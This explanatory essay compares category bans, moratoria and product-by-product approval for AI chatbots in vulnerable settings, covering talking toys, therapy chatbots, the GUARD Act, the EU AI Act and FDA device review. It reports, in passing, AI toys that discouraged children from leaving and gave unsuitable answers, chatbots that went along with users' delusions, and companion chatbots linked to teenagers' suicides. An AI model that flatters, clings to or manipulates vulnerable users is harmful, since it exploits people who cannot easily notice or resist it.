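# Banning Whole Categories of AI or Approving Products One by One in Vulnerable Settings

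## Bans, approvals and vulnerable settings

Several toy makers now sell stuffed animals that hold conversations. A microphone picks up what the child says, and a chatbot (a computer program that replies in ordinary language) makes up an answer for the toy to say aloud. Nobody wrote that answer beforehand. It may be a good explanation of why the moon changes shape, but it may also be wrong or about a subject unsuitable for a four-year-old.

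A government worried about the bear has roughly three options. It can ban all such toys, require each toy to be tested before it goes on sale, or allow sales while setting some design rules and punishing makers whose toys do harm. The same choice comes up with therapy chatbots for patients and talking devices for old people who live alone. In 2026, California and New York both banned AI chatbot toys for a set number of years, according to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) and Hughes's *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (2026).

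The first option is a category ban, which forbids every product of a described kind, regardless of its individual merits. The second is case-by-case approval, in which an authority must assess and clear each product before anyone may sell it for a stated use, as with prescription drugs. Under the third, makers don't need permission, but they must follow the design rules and may have to pay if a child is harmed.

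These options differ largely in who carries the burden of proof, meaning who must supply the evidence and who loses if it is missing. If the law relies on punishment after the fact, the burden falls mostly on the family, who must show that the bear caused the injury. Approval moves the burden to the maker, who must show that the bear is acceptable. Under a category ban, evidence about a single bear doesn't help, and anyone who wants the ban lifted must persuade lawmakers about the whole category. When there is little evidence either way, whoever carries the burden tends to lose, so the choice of rule can decide the outcome before anyone has studied a toy.

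People who favour early action often appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against a possible serious harm before anyone has proved it. The milder versions only rule out lack of proof as an excuse for waiting. The stronger ones require restrictions until someone shows that the product is safe. The principle can be used to support either a category ban or an approval system, so it can't settle the choice between them on its own.

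### How a chatbot product is put together

Most talking toys and therapy apps combine parts from different companies. The words usually come from a general-purpose AI model, which people can put to many uses, most of them not chosen by its developer. The same model may draft letters in an office and produce a toy bear's speech. The product's maker adds written instructions, such as to be a friendly bear, keep answers short and avoid certain subjects. The model receives these along with the conversation, but the child never sees them. Filters check the model's inputs and outputs and block some of them. The user interacts with the whole system through a plush toy or a phone app. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes one such system, ToyTalk, in which children set up their own toy characters. It combines a small language model that Meta publishes for anyone to use, a block of instructions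 that puts the safety rules before the toy's personality, the twelve most recent messages, a running summary of earlier ones, and a speech interface in a web browser.

Companies that sell talking toys often use a conversational model built by another company, which may never have seen the toy. Drawing on research by the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer advocacy organisation, da Costa reports in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that more than twenty children's toys ran on ChatGPT, which OpenAI says is not meant for children. To get access, a toy developer needed little more than an email address and a credit card. One exception is the Indian company Miko, which told reporters that it uses its own conversational model for its robot, according to NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*.

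A toy built on a general-purpose model also has that model's faults. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) lists inaccuracy, unsuitable content and unpredictable behaviour among them, and contrasts today's toys with earlier talking dolls that used much narrower software. Toy makers add guardrails, which are instructions and filters meant to keep a chatbot within bounds, but PIRG's testers found that these "vary in effectiveness" and sometimes fail completely (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). A toy's behaviour can also change after a family buys it, if the maker rewrites the instructions or the developer replaces the model.

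Regulators also sort these products by whether they are companion chatbots and by their intended use. A companion chatbot is an AI system built to hold human-like conversations and sustain a relationship with its user. A toy bear that remembers a child's name, her brother and last week's quarrel fits that description, but a speaker that only sets kitchen timers does not. Intended use is the purpose for which a maker offers a product, and it determines how medical regulators treat that product. A company that offers a chatbot as a treatment for depression may be selling a medical device, but the same software may not be one if the company offers it to help people unwind in the evening.

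### What makes a setting vulnerable

A vulnerable setting is a place or use in which people are less able than usual to notice, resist or recover from harm, because of age, illness, dependence or crisis. A four-year-old has not yet learned that something said in a warm voice can be wrong. A patient with psychosis may be unable, for some weeks, to weigh one belief against another. Someone in a care home who depends on a device for company can see its faults and still be unable to do without it. A person in a suicidal crisis may have sound judgement on every other subject but no time to use it.

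The term "vulnerable settings" avoids relying on a list of vulnerable groups, which *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues can never be complete. Someone who belongs on no such list may be in serious trouble within months, after a diagnosis, a divorce or a lost job. The paper uses a distinction from the philosophers Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds between three kinds of vulnerability. Inherent vulnerability is common to everyone, because anyone can fall ill or be hurt by others. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances such as bereavement or poverty. Pathogenic vulnerability is created or worsened by an attempt to help, as when a chatbot designed to relieve loneliness crowds out the friends who would have relieved it. Pathogenic harm is difficult for regulators to look for because the feature that causes it is the same one that the maker advertises.

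Xu and colleagues make a large concession about children. They think the most important risk to minors is that a machine shapes a child's idea of what a relationship is before the child can question it. This can happen without any sign in the conversation, which leaves age as the only warning. That is a fair reason to base a rule about chatbot toys on age, even if a rule about adults should not be based on diagnosis.

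In most markets, buyers do much of the regulator's work by judging what they are getting, complaining when it is bad, and taking their money elsewhere. Each of these protections fails in a vulnerable setting, starting with judgement. A child cannot check what an AI toy tells her about history or science, and testers often got wrong answers to such questions, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). The toys in those tests were also always agreeable and always available, which to a small child look like signs of a good friend. Adults can have a similar problem. A person may give a glowing review to a chatbot that is harming them by going along with their delusion.

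People can complain about a product only if they notice a problem. A parent buys the bear, but the child talks to it, perhaps in another room, and each sentence may be harmless on its own. Xu and colleagues locate the harm in how a long run of exchanges changes a person's beliefs and attachments, which a parent could not see from overhearing a single reply. Switching is also harder with a toy that a child regards as a friend than with a toaster. Two of the toys PIRG tested sometimes discouraged testers from leaving when they said they had to go. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, made the general point in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025): "It's ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm here."

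A child usually has a parent who can judge a product and complain on the child's behalf. NewsNation reports that Curio, which makes talking plush toys, encourages parents to monitor conversations and choose their own controls, though it is unclear how many do. An adult using a therapy app alone at night has nobody in that role. In this respect the patient is less protected than the child, although the child is the more obvious candidate for a ban.

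### From advice to a permanent ban

Governments have options beyond these three. The table lists measures from mild to strict and shows how each would apply to the bear.

| Measure | May a shop sell the bear? | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against use | Yes | Buyers hear the advice and follow it |
| Risky features off by default | Yes, with (for example) long-term memory off until a parent turns it on | Parents leave the switch alone, or think before they touch it |
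| Conditional approval | Only after an authority clears it, and only on the authority's terms | The tests catch the harm, and the authority acts if they missed it |
| Moratorium | No, until a fixed date | Somebody uses the time to learn something |
| Permanent ban | No, unless lawmakers repeal the ban | The description of the category stays right as products change |

Discouraging a category, the option in the first row, seems to differ from a ban in more than strength, because it acts on buyers while a ban acts on sellers. If a health ministry advises parents against chatbot toys, or a school system declines to buy them, companies can still sell them. A ban removes the buyer's choice. Discouragement has an advantage when evidence is thin. Parents whose child talks more readily to a toy than to a stranger can weigh the advice and go ahead anyway, and the ministry can withdraw the advice quickly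 if it turns out to be mistaken.

The weakness of a warning is that it relies on the buyer's judgement, which vulnerable settings impair. This is less serious for toys, because the advice reaches the parent. Before the 2025 holidays, for example, advocacy groups urged parents to avoid AI toys. With a therapy chatbot, the person reading the warning is often the person in crisis. Turning features off by default has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it protects people who do nothing, but a determined user can turn the features back on in a minute.

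Conditional approval lets a product onto the market for a stated use and on stated terms. The authority might approve the bear for children over six, provided it has no long-term memory, and require a new assessment if the maker changes the underlying model. The terms usually include post-market monitoring, which tracks a product's performance and harms after it goes on sale. For companion products, this monitoring may matter more than the first assessment, because a six-week test will not detect an attachment that takes a year to form.

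A moratorium is a category ban with a fixed end date. It usually relies on a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. While a moratorium is in force, shoppers can't buy the product, just as under a permanent ban. But if the legislature does nothing, a moratorium lapses, whereas a permanent ban continues. A moratorium therefore suits lawmakers who expect to know more in a few years, but not those who think no version of the product could ever be acceptable.

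Any measure strict enough to take a whole category of products off the market also causes displacement, meaning that users move to something else, which may be better or worse. A child who can't have a talking toy bear may get a picture book or an hour with her grandfather instead, or she may get her mother's phone with an ordinary chatbot made for adults.

### Two ways to be wrong

Whichever measure a government picks, it will sometimes let a harmful product onto the market or keep a beneficial one off it. The first error is a false approval, and the second is a false refusal. If the law lets anyone sell anything, a harmful product that goes on sale counts as a false approval even though no official approved it. Every beneficial product that a category ban covers counts as a false refusal. If an authority takes two years to clear a beneficial product, those two years also count as a false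 refusal.

The first error, allowing a harmful product, is usually easier to see than the second, blocking a good one. If a toy says something dreadful to a child, there is a recording and a brand name, and a reporter soon picks up the story, but there is nothing to report when a good toy never reaches the shops. PIRG, a severe critic of these products, grants that chatbots could give children personalised help with learning, and cites research in which they improved children's language skills, as The National (2025) notes. If a bear that would have helped a girl to read three months sooner is never sold, neither she nor her parents nor the regulator will know that she missed anything.

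An official who worries about blame therefore has a reason to refuse a product whatever its actual harms and benefits. The strength of this incentive depends on the product. Patients who know that a treatment exists but cannot get it will organise and protest, so a false refusal in medicine can become very visible. A false refusal of a talking bear is less visible because children do not organise to demand one.

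Some false approvals stay hidden too. If a toy teaches a child to expect friends who never disagree, the damage may appear ten years later, mixed up with the effects of school, family and everything else, and nobody will trace it to the toy. The usual assumption that harm is visible and lost benefit is hidden fits sudden injuries best. When companion products cause harm slowly, a regulator may be unable to see either kind of mistake.

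## The case for banning a whole category

Supporters of category bans start from the worry that damage from a talking toy may take ten years to show, and that many children will have used the toys by the time a government has proof. Their argument has five premises: the harm is grave or hard to undo; it comes from what the products share rather than from one maker's carelessness; the users cannot protect themselves; official review is slow or absent while sales grow; and delaying the products does little harm. Supporters rarely present the premises in that order, but most of what they said for the 2026 toy bans in California and New York falls under one of them.

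### The argument from danger and delay

Most of the evidence of grave harm involves older children and chatbots that were not built into toys. Sewell Setzer died by suicide in Florida in February 2024, aged 14, after forming an intense attachment to a companion chatbot. Adam Raine, who was 16, died in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 867, describes Setzer's death in the California Assembly privacy committee's analysis of the bill and adds that companies are now putting the same technology into toys. Setzer's death is weaker evidence about toys than it looks. The analysis lists no death linked to a toy, and a four-year-old with a talking bear in the living room is in a very different position from a teenager months into a romance with a fictional character.

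For small children, the claimed harm is slower. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics told the committee that children develop social and emotional skills through relationships with adults and other children, and through imaginative play. Companies design companion chatbots to imitate those relationships. A recall five years later would not give a child back their early years. But the studies in the paediatricians' letter mostly concern adolescents and heavy users, and some report only that heavy use goes along with loneliness, which may be because lonely people use chatbots more. Such harm to toddlers is plausible, but these studies do not establish it.

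Evidence that some toys are bad would justify action against their makers. Banning the rest is justified only if the fault lies in something all the toys share, and supporters think it lies in the language model. *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026) quotes R.J. Cross of PIRG, whose California group CALPIRG backed SB 867: "There's no reason to throw general-purpose large language models at our children." Padilla's office adds in a fact sheet on the bill that one flaw could affect millions of children at once.

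PIRG's own 2026 tests count partly against this premise, because the results varied by maker. Giella reports strong guardrails on one of Curio's plush toys, and a Miko robot that had become less clingy than the year before. Crude failures, such as a bear explaining how to light a match, seem to depend a good deal on the maker. The worry about attachment is a stronger objection to the whole category. California's law covers only chatbots that can sustain a relationship with the user, so every toy it bans has the trait that troubles the paediatricians.

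Small children are poor at judging a toy or giving it up. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's ban, says children under five cannot yet tell an AI from a human, according to the Office of Senator Gounardes' *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026). He sees the greatest risk for children who are isolated or who have depression, anxiety or autism. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 867, told the Assembly committee that young children often credit talking machines with human-like knowledge and intentions, and may therefore follow bad recommendations. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York said parents should not have to worry about "dangerous chatbots disguised as toys". Of the five premises, this one has the firmest support, at least for the youngest children, but it is weaker for a fifteen-year-old, whom California's ban also covers.

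Critics of slow review point first to a gap in existing toy law. California has strict rules on toxic substances and choking hazards, but they don't cover what a toy says. Padilla also wrote SB 243, a 2025 law that requires operators of companion chatbots to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours. His office complains in a fact sheet that these protections were barely taking effect when AI toys reached the shops. Meanwhile, Mattel, the maker of Barbie, had announced a partnership with OpenAI. Supporters do not expect companies to fill the gap on their own. "I'm done with 'trust us,'" Senator Richard Blumenthal said of the technology industry, according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*.

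This premise matters most to the choice between a ban and an approval system, because grave harm to defenceless users would justify either. If a competent authority already tested toys before sale, approval would protect children without keeping good toys from them. A ban makes most sense where no such authority exists and building one will take years. Children Now defends SB 867 on roughly this ground, writing that it "gives time for policymakers and experts to develop safety standards". The argument therefore supports a moratorium more than a permanent ban.

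A ban could also keep useful products from people while it is in force. Cross grants that there could be room for toys that are educational tools, but says the present ones are general-purpose chatbots designed to be a child's friend. Gounardes' office points out that blocks, dolls and puzzles already build problem-solving and social skills. The paediatricians stress that SB 867 does not restrict educational technology or ordinary interactive toys. The case that little is lost by waiting is fairly convincing for toys, but much less so for therapy, where a patient on a six-month waiting list may lose the only help available in the middle of the night.

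Most of this argument can be tested, though how much weight to give a lost friendship or a missed bedtime story is a question of values. Researchers can study whether the toys stunt social skills, whether better-made ones avoid the problem, and whether children learn anything from them. Someone who supports a ban for these reasons should be ready to drop it if the results favor the toys.

### Objections that no improvement would meet

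Other people would oppose these products however well they worked. Someone who relied on the five premises ought to welcome a chatbot teddy bear that never said anything unsuitable, stored no recordings and taught a child to read. Gounardes might still oppose it. Route Fifty's *New York lawmaker wants moratorium on sale of AI chatbot-enabled kids’ toys* (2026) reports that he told an audience in March that there was "no way in hell" he thought a teddy bear or Barbie doll should have a chatbot in it.

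Sesame Workshop, which makes *Sesame Street*, has ruled out AI versions of its characters. Its chief executive, Sherrie Rollins Westin, told Fortune that an AI-powered Elmo would risk competing with the connection between adult and child. This is a claim about consequences that researchers could in principle check. But better guardrails would not reduce the risk she describes, and it would grow as the toy became more charming.

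On a rights-based view, a company wrongs a child by selling her a simulated friendship when she is too young to know that it is simulated, even if she comes to no harm. The paediatricians' letter has a trace of this view in its statement that "children should not be the testing ground for unregulated AI companionship products", since an experiment on someone who cannot consent may be wrong even if it turns out well.

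Ordinary teddy bears are a problem for this view. Children have always made friends with toys, and nobody thinks the manufacturers wronged them. A defender might reply that a child makes up both sides of a conversation with a teddy bear, whereas a chatbot toy is a company's product that talks back, and the company may profit from keeping her talking. That difference is real, but whether it amounts to a wrong is a moral question that five years of studies will not answer.

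Supporters of the toy bans often argue both that selling a child an artificial friend is wrong in principle and that experts need time to study the toys. By June, Gounardes was describing his bill as a temporary pause to allow that study. People can honestly hold both views, but the objection in principle would still apply after the moratorium ended.

### The toy bans in California and New York

Both toy bans became law in the autumn of 2026. California's ban passed the state Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1, according to the Office of Senator Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*. The table compares the final text of SB 867 with the New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026).

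| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 10 September 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
| Ends | 1 January 2031 | Five years after it takes effect in February 2027 |
| Age of the children | Under 16 | 12 and under |
| Banned contents | A companion chatbot, meaning an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship | An "AI companion", as an existing New York law defines it |
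| Banned acts | Making, selling or exchanging the toy, stocking it for sale, offering it to retailers | Making, exchanging, distributing or selling the toy, holding it for sale |
| Who can go to court | A person whom a violation has injured | The state attorney general |
| What the court can award | An order to stop, legal fees, and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | An order to stop, and up to $15,000 a day for each violation |

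Neither text gives a maker any way to earn an exemption, however well its bear does in tests.

California's ban originally covered toys for under-18s, but lawmakers later lowered the age to 16. The law's definition of a companion chatbot excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir emotion. Both states restrict trade in the toys, so a family that already owns a talking bear may keep using it.

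The two states differ most in enforcement. In California, a person must have suffered an injury to sue, so families must still prove in court some of what the ban was meant to spare them from proving. In New York, the attorney general can act against even a company that is only about to break the law, without proving that anyone was harmed. New York's approach better fits the case for a ban, which rests on harms that are slow and hard to prove. Shops in California still have reason to be careful, because the California Retailers Association asked that a shop be liable only if it knew a toy broke the rules, and the final text contains no such condition.

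New York's law covers online sellers as well as shops. But Hughes notes that it came too late for the 2026 holiday season, and Hochul could only warn parents to choose carefully. Gounardes' office says a task force of state agencies would study the toys during the ban, though the Assembly text does not create one.

A month before signing the toy ban, Hochul signed a broader law on chatbots. It requires companies to block harmful features for users under 18, including pretending to be a friend (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). New York therefore restricts what a chatbot app may do with a ten-year-old but bans chatbot toys outright, although the same model may run both.

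### Therapy as a licensed profession

States have mostly treated therapy chatbots as a question of who may practise a profession. Illinois and Nevada restricted them in 2025, and five more states, including Colorado, Maine and Rhode Island, followed in 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). These bans rest largely on the states' existing power to license mental health professionals. An unlicensed person may not offer psychotherapy, and the new laws apply much the same rule to software.

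*New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy* (Silverboard and Santana, 2025) describes a law that took effect in August 2025. Nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy in the state unless a licensed professional performs it. The ban covers a chatbot working alone if it makes recommendations to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health condition. Licensed therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, talk to clients therapeutically or detect clients' emotions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. They may use it for scheduling and billing, and for keeping notes if the client consents in writing. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

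Nevada's law, Assembly Bill 406, mainly restricts what developers can offer. It bars companies from supplying an AI system programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, and from claiming that their systems can provide such care. It also bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of counsellors and psychologists.

Rhode Island's version has been in force since 22 June 2026. It essentially bars AI from practising therapy and stops clinicians from using it to interpret emotions or create treatment plans, News From The States reports. Therapists may still use AI for administrative tasks and, with notice and consent, for some supporting ones. Senator Lori Urso, who sponsored the law with Representative Tina Spears, spoke of harm from systems "whose operation is often inconsistent with professional standards", in the Rhode Island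 General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026). The state passed a separate law that sets safety rules for companion chatbots instead of banning them, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026).

Under the licensing approach, a chatbot that beat the average therapist in a large trial would still be illegal to offer as therapy in Illinois. This is odd because the state acted partly for an empirical reason, namely news stories about chatbots that gave inaccurate or harmful recommendations. One defence is that a licence also gives the patient someone to hold responsible, who can lose the right to practise after serious misconduct. Good trial results would not answer that argument, because it does not depend on chatbots being dangerous.

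### The GUARD Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), or GUARD Act, is a bill that would apply a category ban to AI companions for everyone under 18. It defines an AI companion as a chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. Companies would have to block minors from any such product and would face penalties of up to $100,000 for each violation. The ban would have no end date, and the bill includes no process for a company to show that its companion is safe for teenagers.

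The ban is harder to carry out than a toy ban because adults could keep using the same companions. Toys are designed for children, but a chatbot company has to find out how old each user is. The House text would therefore require an account and an age check for every user of every chatbot it covers, companion or not. Entering a birth date would not be enough. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners proved their age with government identification or another reliable method. Much of the burden of protecting minors would thus fall on adults, who would have to identify themselves even to use a chatbot for ordinary tasks.

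The bill also contains rules that are not category bans. Every chatbot would have to tell users that it is not human, both at the start of a conversation and every thirty minutes after that. A company would commit an offence if it offered a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that the chatbot encouraged suicide or risked drawing minors into sexual conduct.

The bill has broad support, much of it led by bereaved parents. More than 400 parents, including the mothers of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee before it voted, according to Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns for the bill. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, concluded in 2025 that nobody under 18 should use companion apps, which matches the bill's age limit. The lead sponsor, Senator Josh Hawley, called the bill "very modest" in IAPP's *US Senate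 Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*, and pointed out that companies could still offer children age-appropriate chatbots for learning and leisure.

The committee approved the bill by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026. It reported an amended version to the full Senate on 11 May, and the bill was then listed for a floor vote, according to Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act*, whose record runs to 13 May. The committee's unanimous approval does not oblige Senate leaders to schedule that vote. Hawley demanded that the majority leader, John Thune, schedule it immediately and threatened to force a vote, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. The bill needs to pass both chambers and get the president's signature, and would take effect 180 days after that.

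### School districts

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content on request. New York City banned student use in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, Education Week reported that month. These restrictions cover a far wider category than the toy laws do, including writing tutors as well as artificial friends. Their reach is narrower, though, because districts have no power over shops or app stores, and students can still use chatbots at home. The bans therefore affect sellers much as a large customer's refusal to buy would.

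### Prohibited practices in the European Union

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act lists practices that are illegal throughout the EU. The first prohibitions have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. One of them covers AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability because of age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It applies only if the system aims to materially distort the person's behaviour, or has that effect, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. By the definition used for the toy laws, this is not a category ban, because a harmless talking bear stays legal and the burden is on an authority to show that a particular bear meets all these conditions.

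The Act's rule on emotion recognition is much closer to a ban on a whole category. Nobody may sell or use AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, unless the system is used for medical or safety reasons. A school may not use cameras to work out which pupils are bored, however accurate the software is. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission limits the rule to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, and interprets the exception narrowly. A medical device that tracks a pupil's distress as part of treatment could qualify for the exception, but general monitoring of employees' stress could not.

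The Act's preamble gives two reasons for this ban. The first is that the science is doubtful, because people express emotion differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions vary from day to day. The second is the imbalance of power at work and at school, where people can hardly refuse to take part. Better technology would weaken the first reason but might strengthen the second, because an employer who could accurately read every worker's mood would have more power over them.

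The newest prohibition covers "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, as well as AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children. Lawmakers added it through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that came into force in July, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. The case for a category ban is simplest here and barely depends on the five premises. An approval system would have nothing useful to test, since a more convincing fake does more harm to the person in the picture.

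## The case for judging each product

Testing makes more sense for a therapy chatbot than for a nudification app, because a good chatbot may help a patient whom a bad one would hurt. Supporters of case-by-case approval think most products in vulnerable settings are more like the therapy chatbot, and they want approval to block harmful products while still allowing helpful ones.

Chatbots with the same purpose can differ a great deal. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College told advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that his team's early versions of an AI therapist, trained on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, gave unsafe or ineffective replies. The team then trained another chatbot, Therabot, on material that experts had written for the purpose. In a randomised trial of Therabot, symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved strongly, according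 to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

Approval also requires a test that separates good chatbots from bad ones. Experts disagree about how well any test can do this for software that writes a new reply each time. But a test that misses some faults can still do better than a rule that treats all products the same.

Another argument for approving products one by one is that it rewards companies for making them safer, whereas under a category ban no company can earn anything by doing so. Without approval, a patient choosing between two therapy apps can't tell which company paid for trials and which paid only for advertising, so the careful company bears a cost that its rival avoids. Approval gives the careful company a return on that spending and keeps the rival off the market until it does the same work. Insurers add to the reward. Bradley Karlin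 of ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, told the FDA's advisers that insurers tend to cover digital treatments that the FDA has cleared for prescription, and don't yet cover chatbots that work entirely alone.

A company can also challenge a refusal more easily than a ban, which only lawmakers can lift. If the FDA turns down a device, the company can ask a more senior official to review the decision, or reapply with better data or a more modest claim.

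### How the United States reviews medical devices

American law sorts medical devices by risk into class I (low), class II (moderate) and class III (high). Most class I devices, such as simple bandages, need no review before sale. The rest have three main routes to market.

The most common route is the 510(k), named after a section of the statute. The maker picks a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale, and argues that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one and doesn't raise different safety questions.

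A new kind of device may have no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA judges the device on its own evidence. If the FDA accepts the device, it creates a new device type with its own rules, known as special controls, and later makers can use the first device as their predicate. For existing software treatments that don't use AI, these controls include well-controlled clinical trials, so a later company can't rely only on the first company's evidence.

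High-risk devices, such as heart valves, generally need premarket approval. The maker must provide scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that its device is safe and effective, and can't rely on the device's similarity to an older product.

The case for approval is weakest on the 510(k) route, because similarity to an older product is poor evidence that a new one works. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told the FDA's advisers that therapy chatbots should have to go through De Novo or premarket approval, with randomised trials. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that the FDA had previously cleared digital devices on limited evidence.

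None of this applies unless the product's intended use makes it a medical device. The FDA distinguishes between software that is not a device, low-risk functions that it could regulate but chooses not to, and devices that need review. Slingshot AI presents its chatbot, Ash, as a wellness product for stress and relationship problems, and repeatedly tells users that Ash can't diagnose them. If the company sold Ash as a treatment for major depression, it would need the FDA's permission. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added generative AI to an over-the-counter product in 2024 to give wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no FDA submission.

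Makers decide what they claim about a product, but they can't control how people use it. Zuckerman objected that a vulnerable person can quickly go from a mild problem to a crisis while using the same wellness app. The law firm Steptoe notes OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, although the FDA has never reviewed it for that use. Requiring approval therefore burdens a company that openly offers treatment, but not the maker of a general chatbot that people use for the same thing. The FDA also couldn't review an ordinary talking bear, because nobody offers it as a treatment, so requiring approval for toys would take a separate law.

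### A therapy chatbot before the FDA's advisers

In November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot, built on a large language model, that imitates a human therapist. In the scenario, a doctor has diagnosed a patient with major depressive disorder. The patient keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software, so the doctor prescribes the chatbot. The patient must be at least 22 and uses it alone at home.

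The committee saw benefits, particularly for patients in rural areas and others with little access to therapy. It also listed ways the chatbot could go wrong, such as missing signs of self-harm or inventing advice. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records suggested precautions. A clinician should examine the patient first, in case drug use or a metabolic illness is causing the symptoms, and the two should agree on a plan in case the symptoms get worse. The app could also have a one-tap button for getting further help.

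Members wanted trials to include patients like those who would use the product, and to count how often the product missed a safety problem. They doubted the value of comparing its users with people on a waiting list, since users may do better just from getting some attention. Testing could begin with clinicians watching the chatbot closely, then give it more independence in steps.

The FDA then varied the imaginary product to see whether the committee's answers changed. The committee considered it much riskier to sell the chatbot without a prescription, even to people who already had a diagnosis. A version that made the depression diagnosis itself worried members more, and one that diagnosed and treated several conditions related to sadness worried them most. For patients aged 21 and under, members wanted continuous oversight by clinicians and large trials designed for young people, and they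 were strongly uncomfortable with any use without a prescription.

This exercise supports product-by-product approval, because the answers for much the same software were very different depending on who would use it and how. A category ban would treat all those uses alike. But approval can also include temporary exclusions much like bans. Abrams, for example, wanted no child or adolescent to use autonomous AI therapy until trials had shown that it was safe and effective in adults.

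### What the FDA has allowed so far

UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, is the closest thing to a precedent. A patient reports blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app gives instructions about insulin. Steptoe explains that a language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose by following a plan the patient's clinician has set. If the patient reports a symptom the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

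UpDoc received 510(k) clearance on 23 December 2025, after 85 days. Its predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin calculator, and both are, oddly, classified under a regulation for devices that predict lung function. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* marks clinical studies as "Not applicable". The company instead supplied software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app without making dangerous mistakes.

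The FDA also cleared a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes that UpDoc may make without a new application. UpDoc can add languages or new insulin products, for example, but the same inputs must always produce the same dose. A change outside the plan needs a new review if it could significantly affect safety. Such plans partly address the problem of a product that changes after a family or patient has started using it.

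UpDoc shows that approval can influence design, since the company won clearance for a conversational product by keeping the model away from the dangerous decision. It is a much weaker precedent for therapy chatbots, because the conversation is itself the treatment and a developer cannot move the risky part to a separate calculator.

UpDoc calls its app the first FDA-cleared medical software with a language model that talks to patients. But after the August discussion paper came out, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. The FDA's decision summary for UpDoc does not mention a language model, so the most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that the agency sees the app as a dose calculator with a conversational way to enter data.

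Steptoe writes that none of the FDA's authorised AI devices is for mental health, which is too broad. The FDA told the committee that none used *generative* AI for a mental health condition, and officials at the same meeting described authorised aids for diagnosing autism and assessing ADHD. Moen counts six AI aids for diagnosing autism on the FDA's list (*can a chatbot diagnose you?*, 2026). Moen checked the list again on 29 September 2026, when it held 1,614 AI devices, and found no generative product for a mental health condition (*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, 2026).

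| Product | Status with the FDA |
|---|---|
| AI aids for diagnosing autism | Authorised |
| Some prescription software treatments that don't hold conversations, such as Motivista for schizophrenia | Authorised |
| Generative AI that diagnoses or treats a mental health condition | None authorised |
| Limbic's AI voice therapy | Not authorised, but allowed in a pilot |
| General chatbots that people use for emotional support | Not reviewed for that use |

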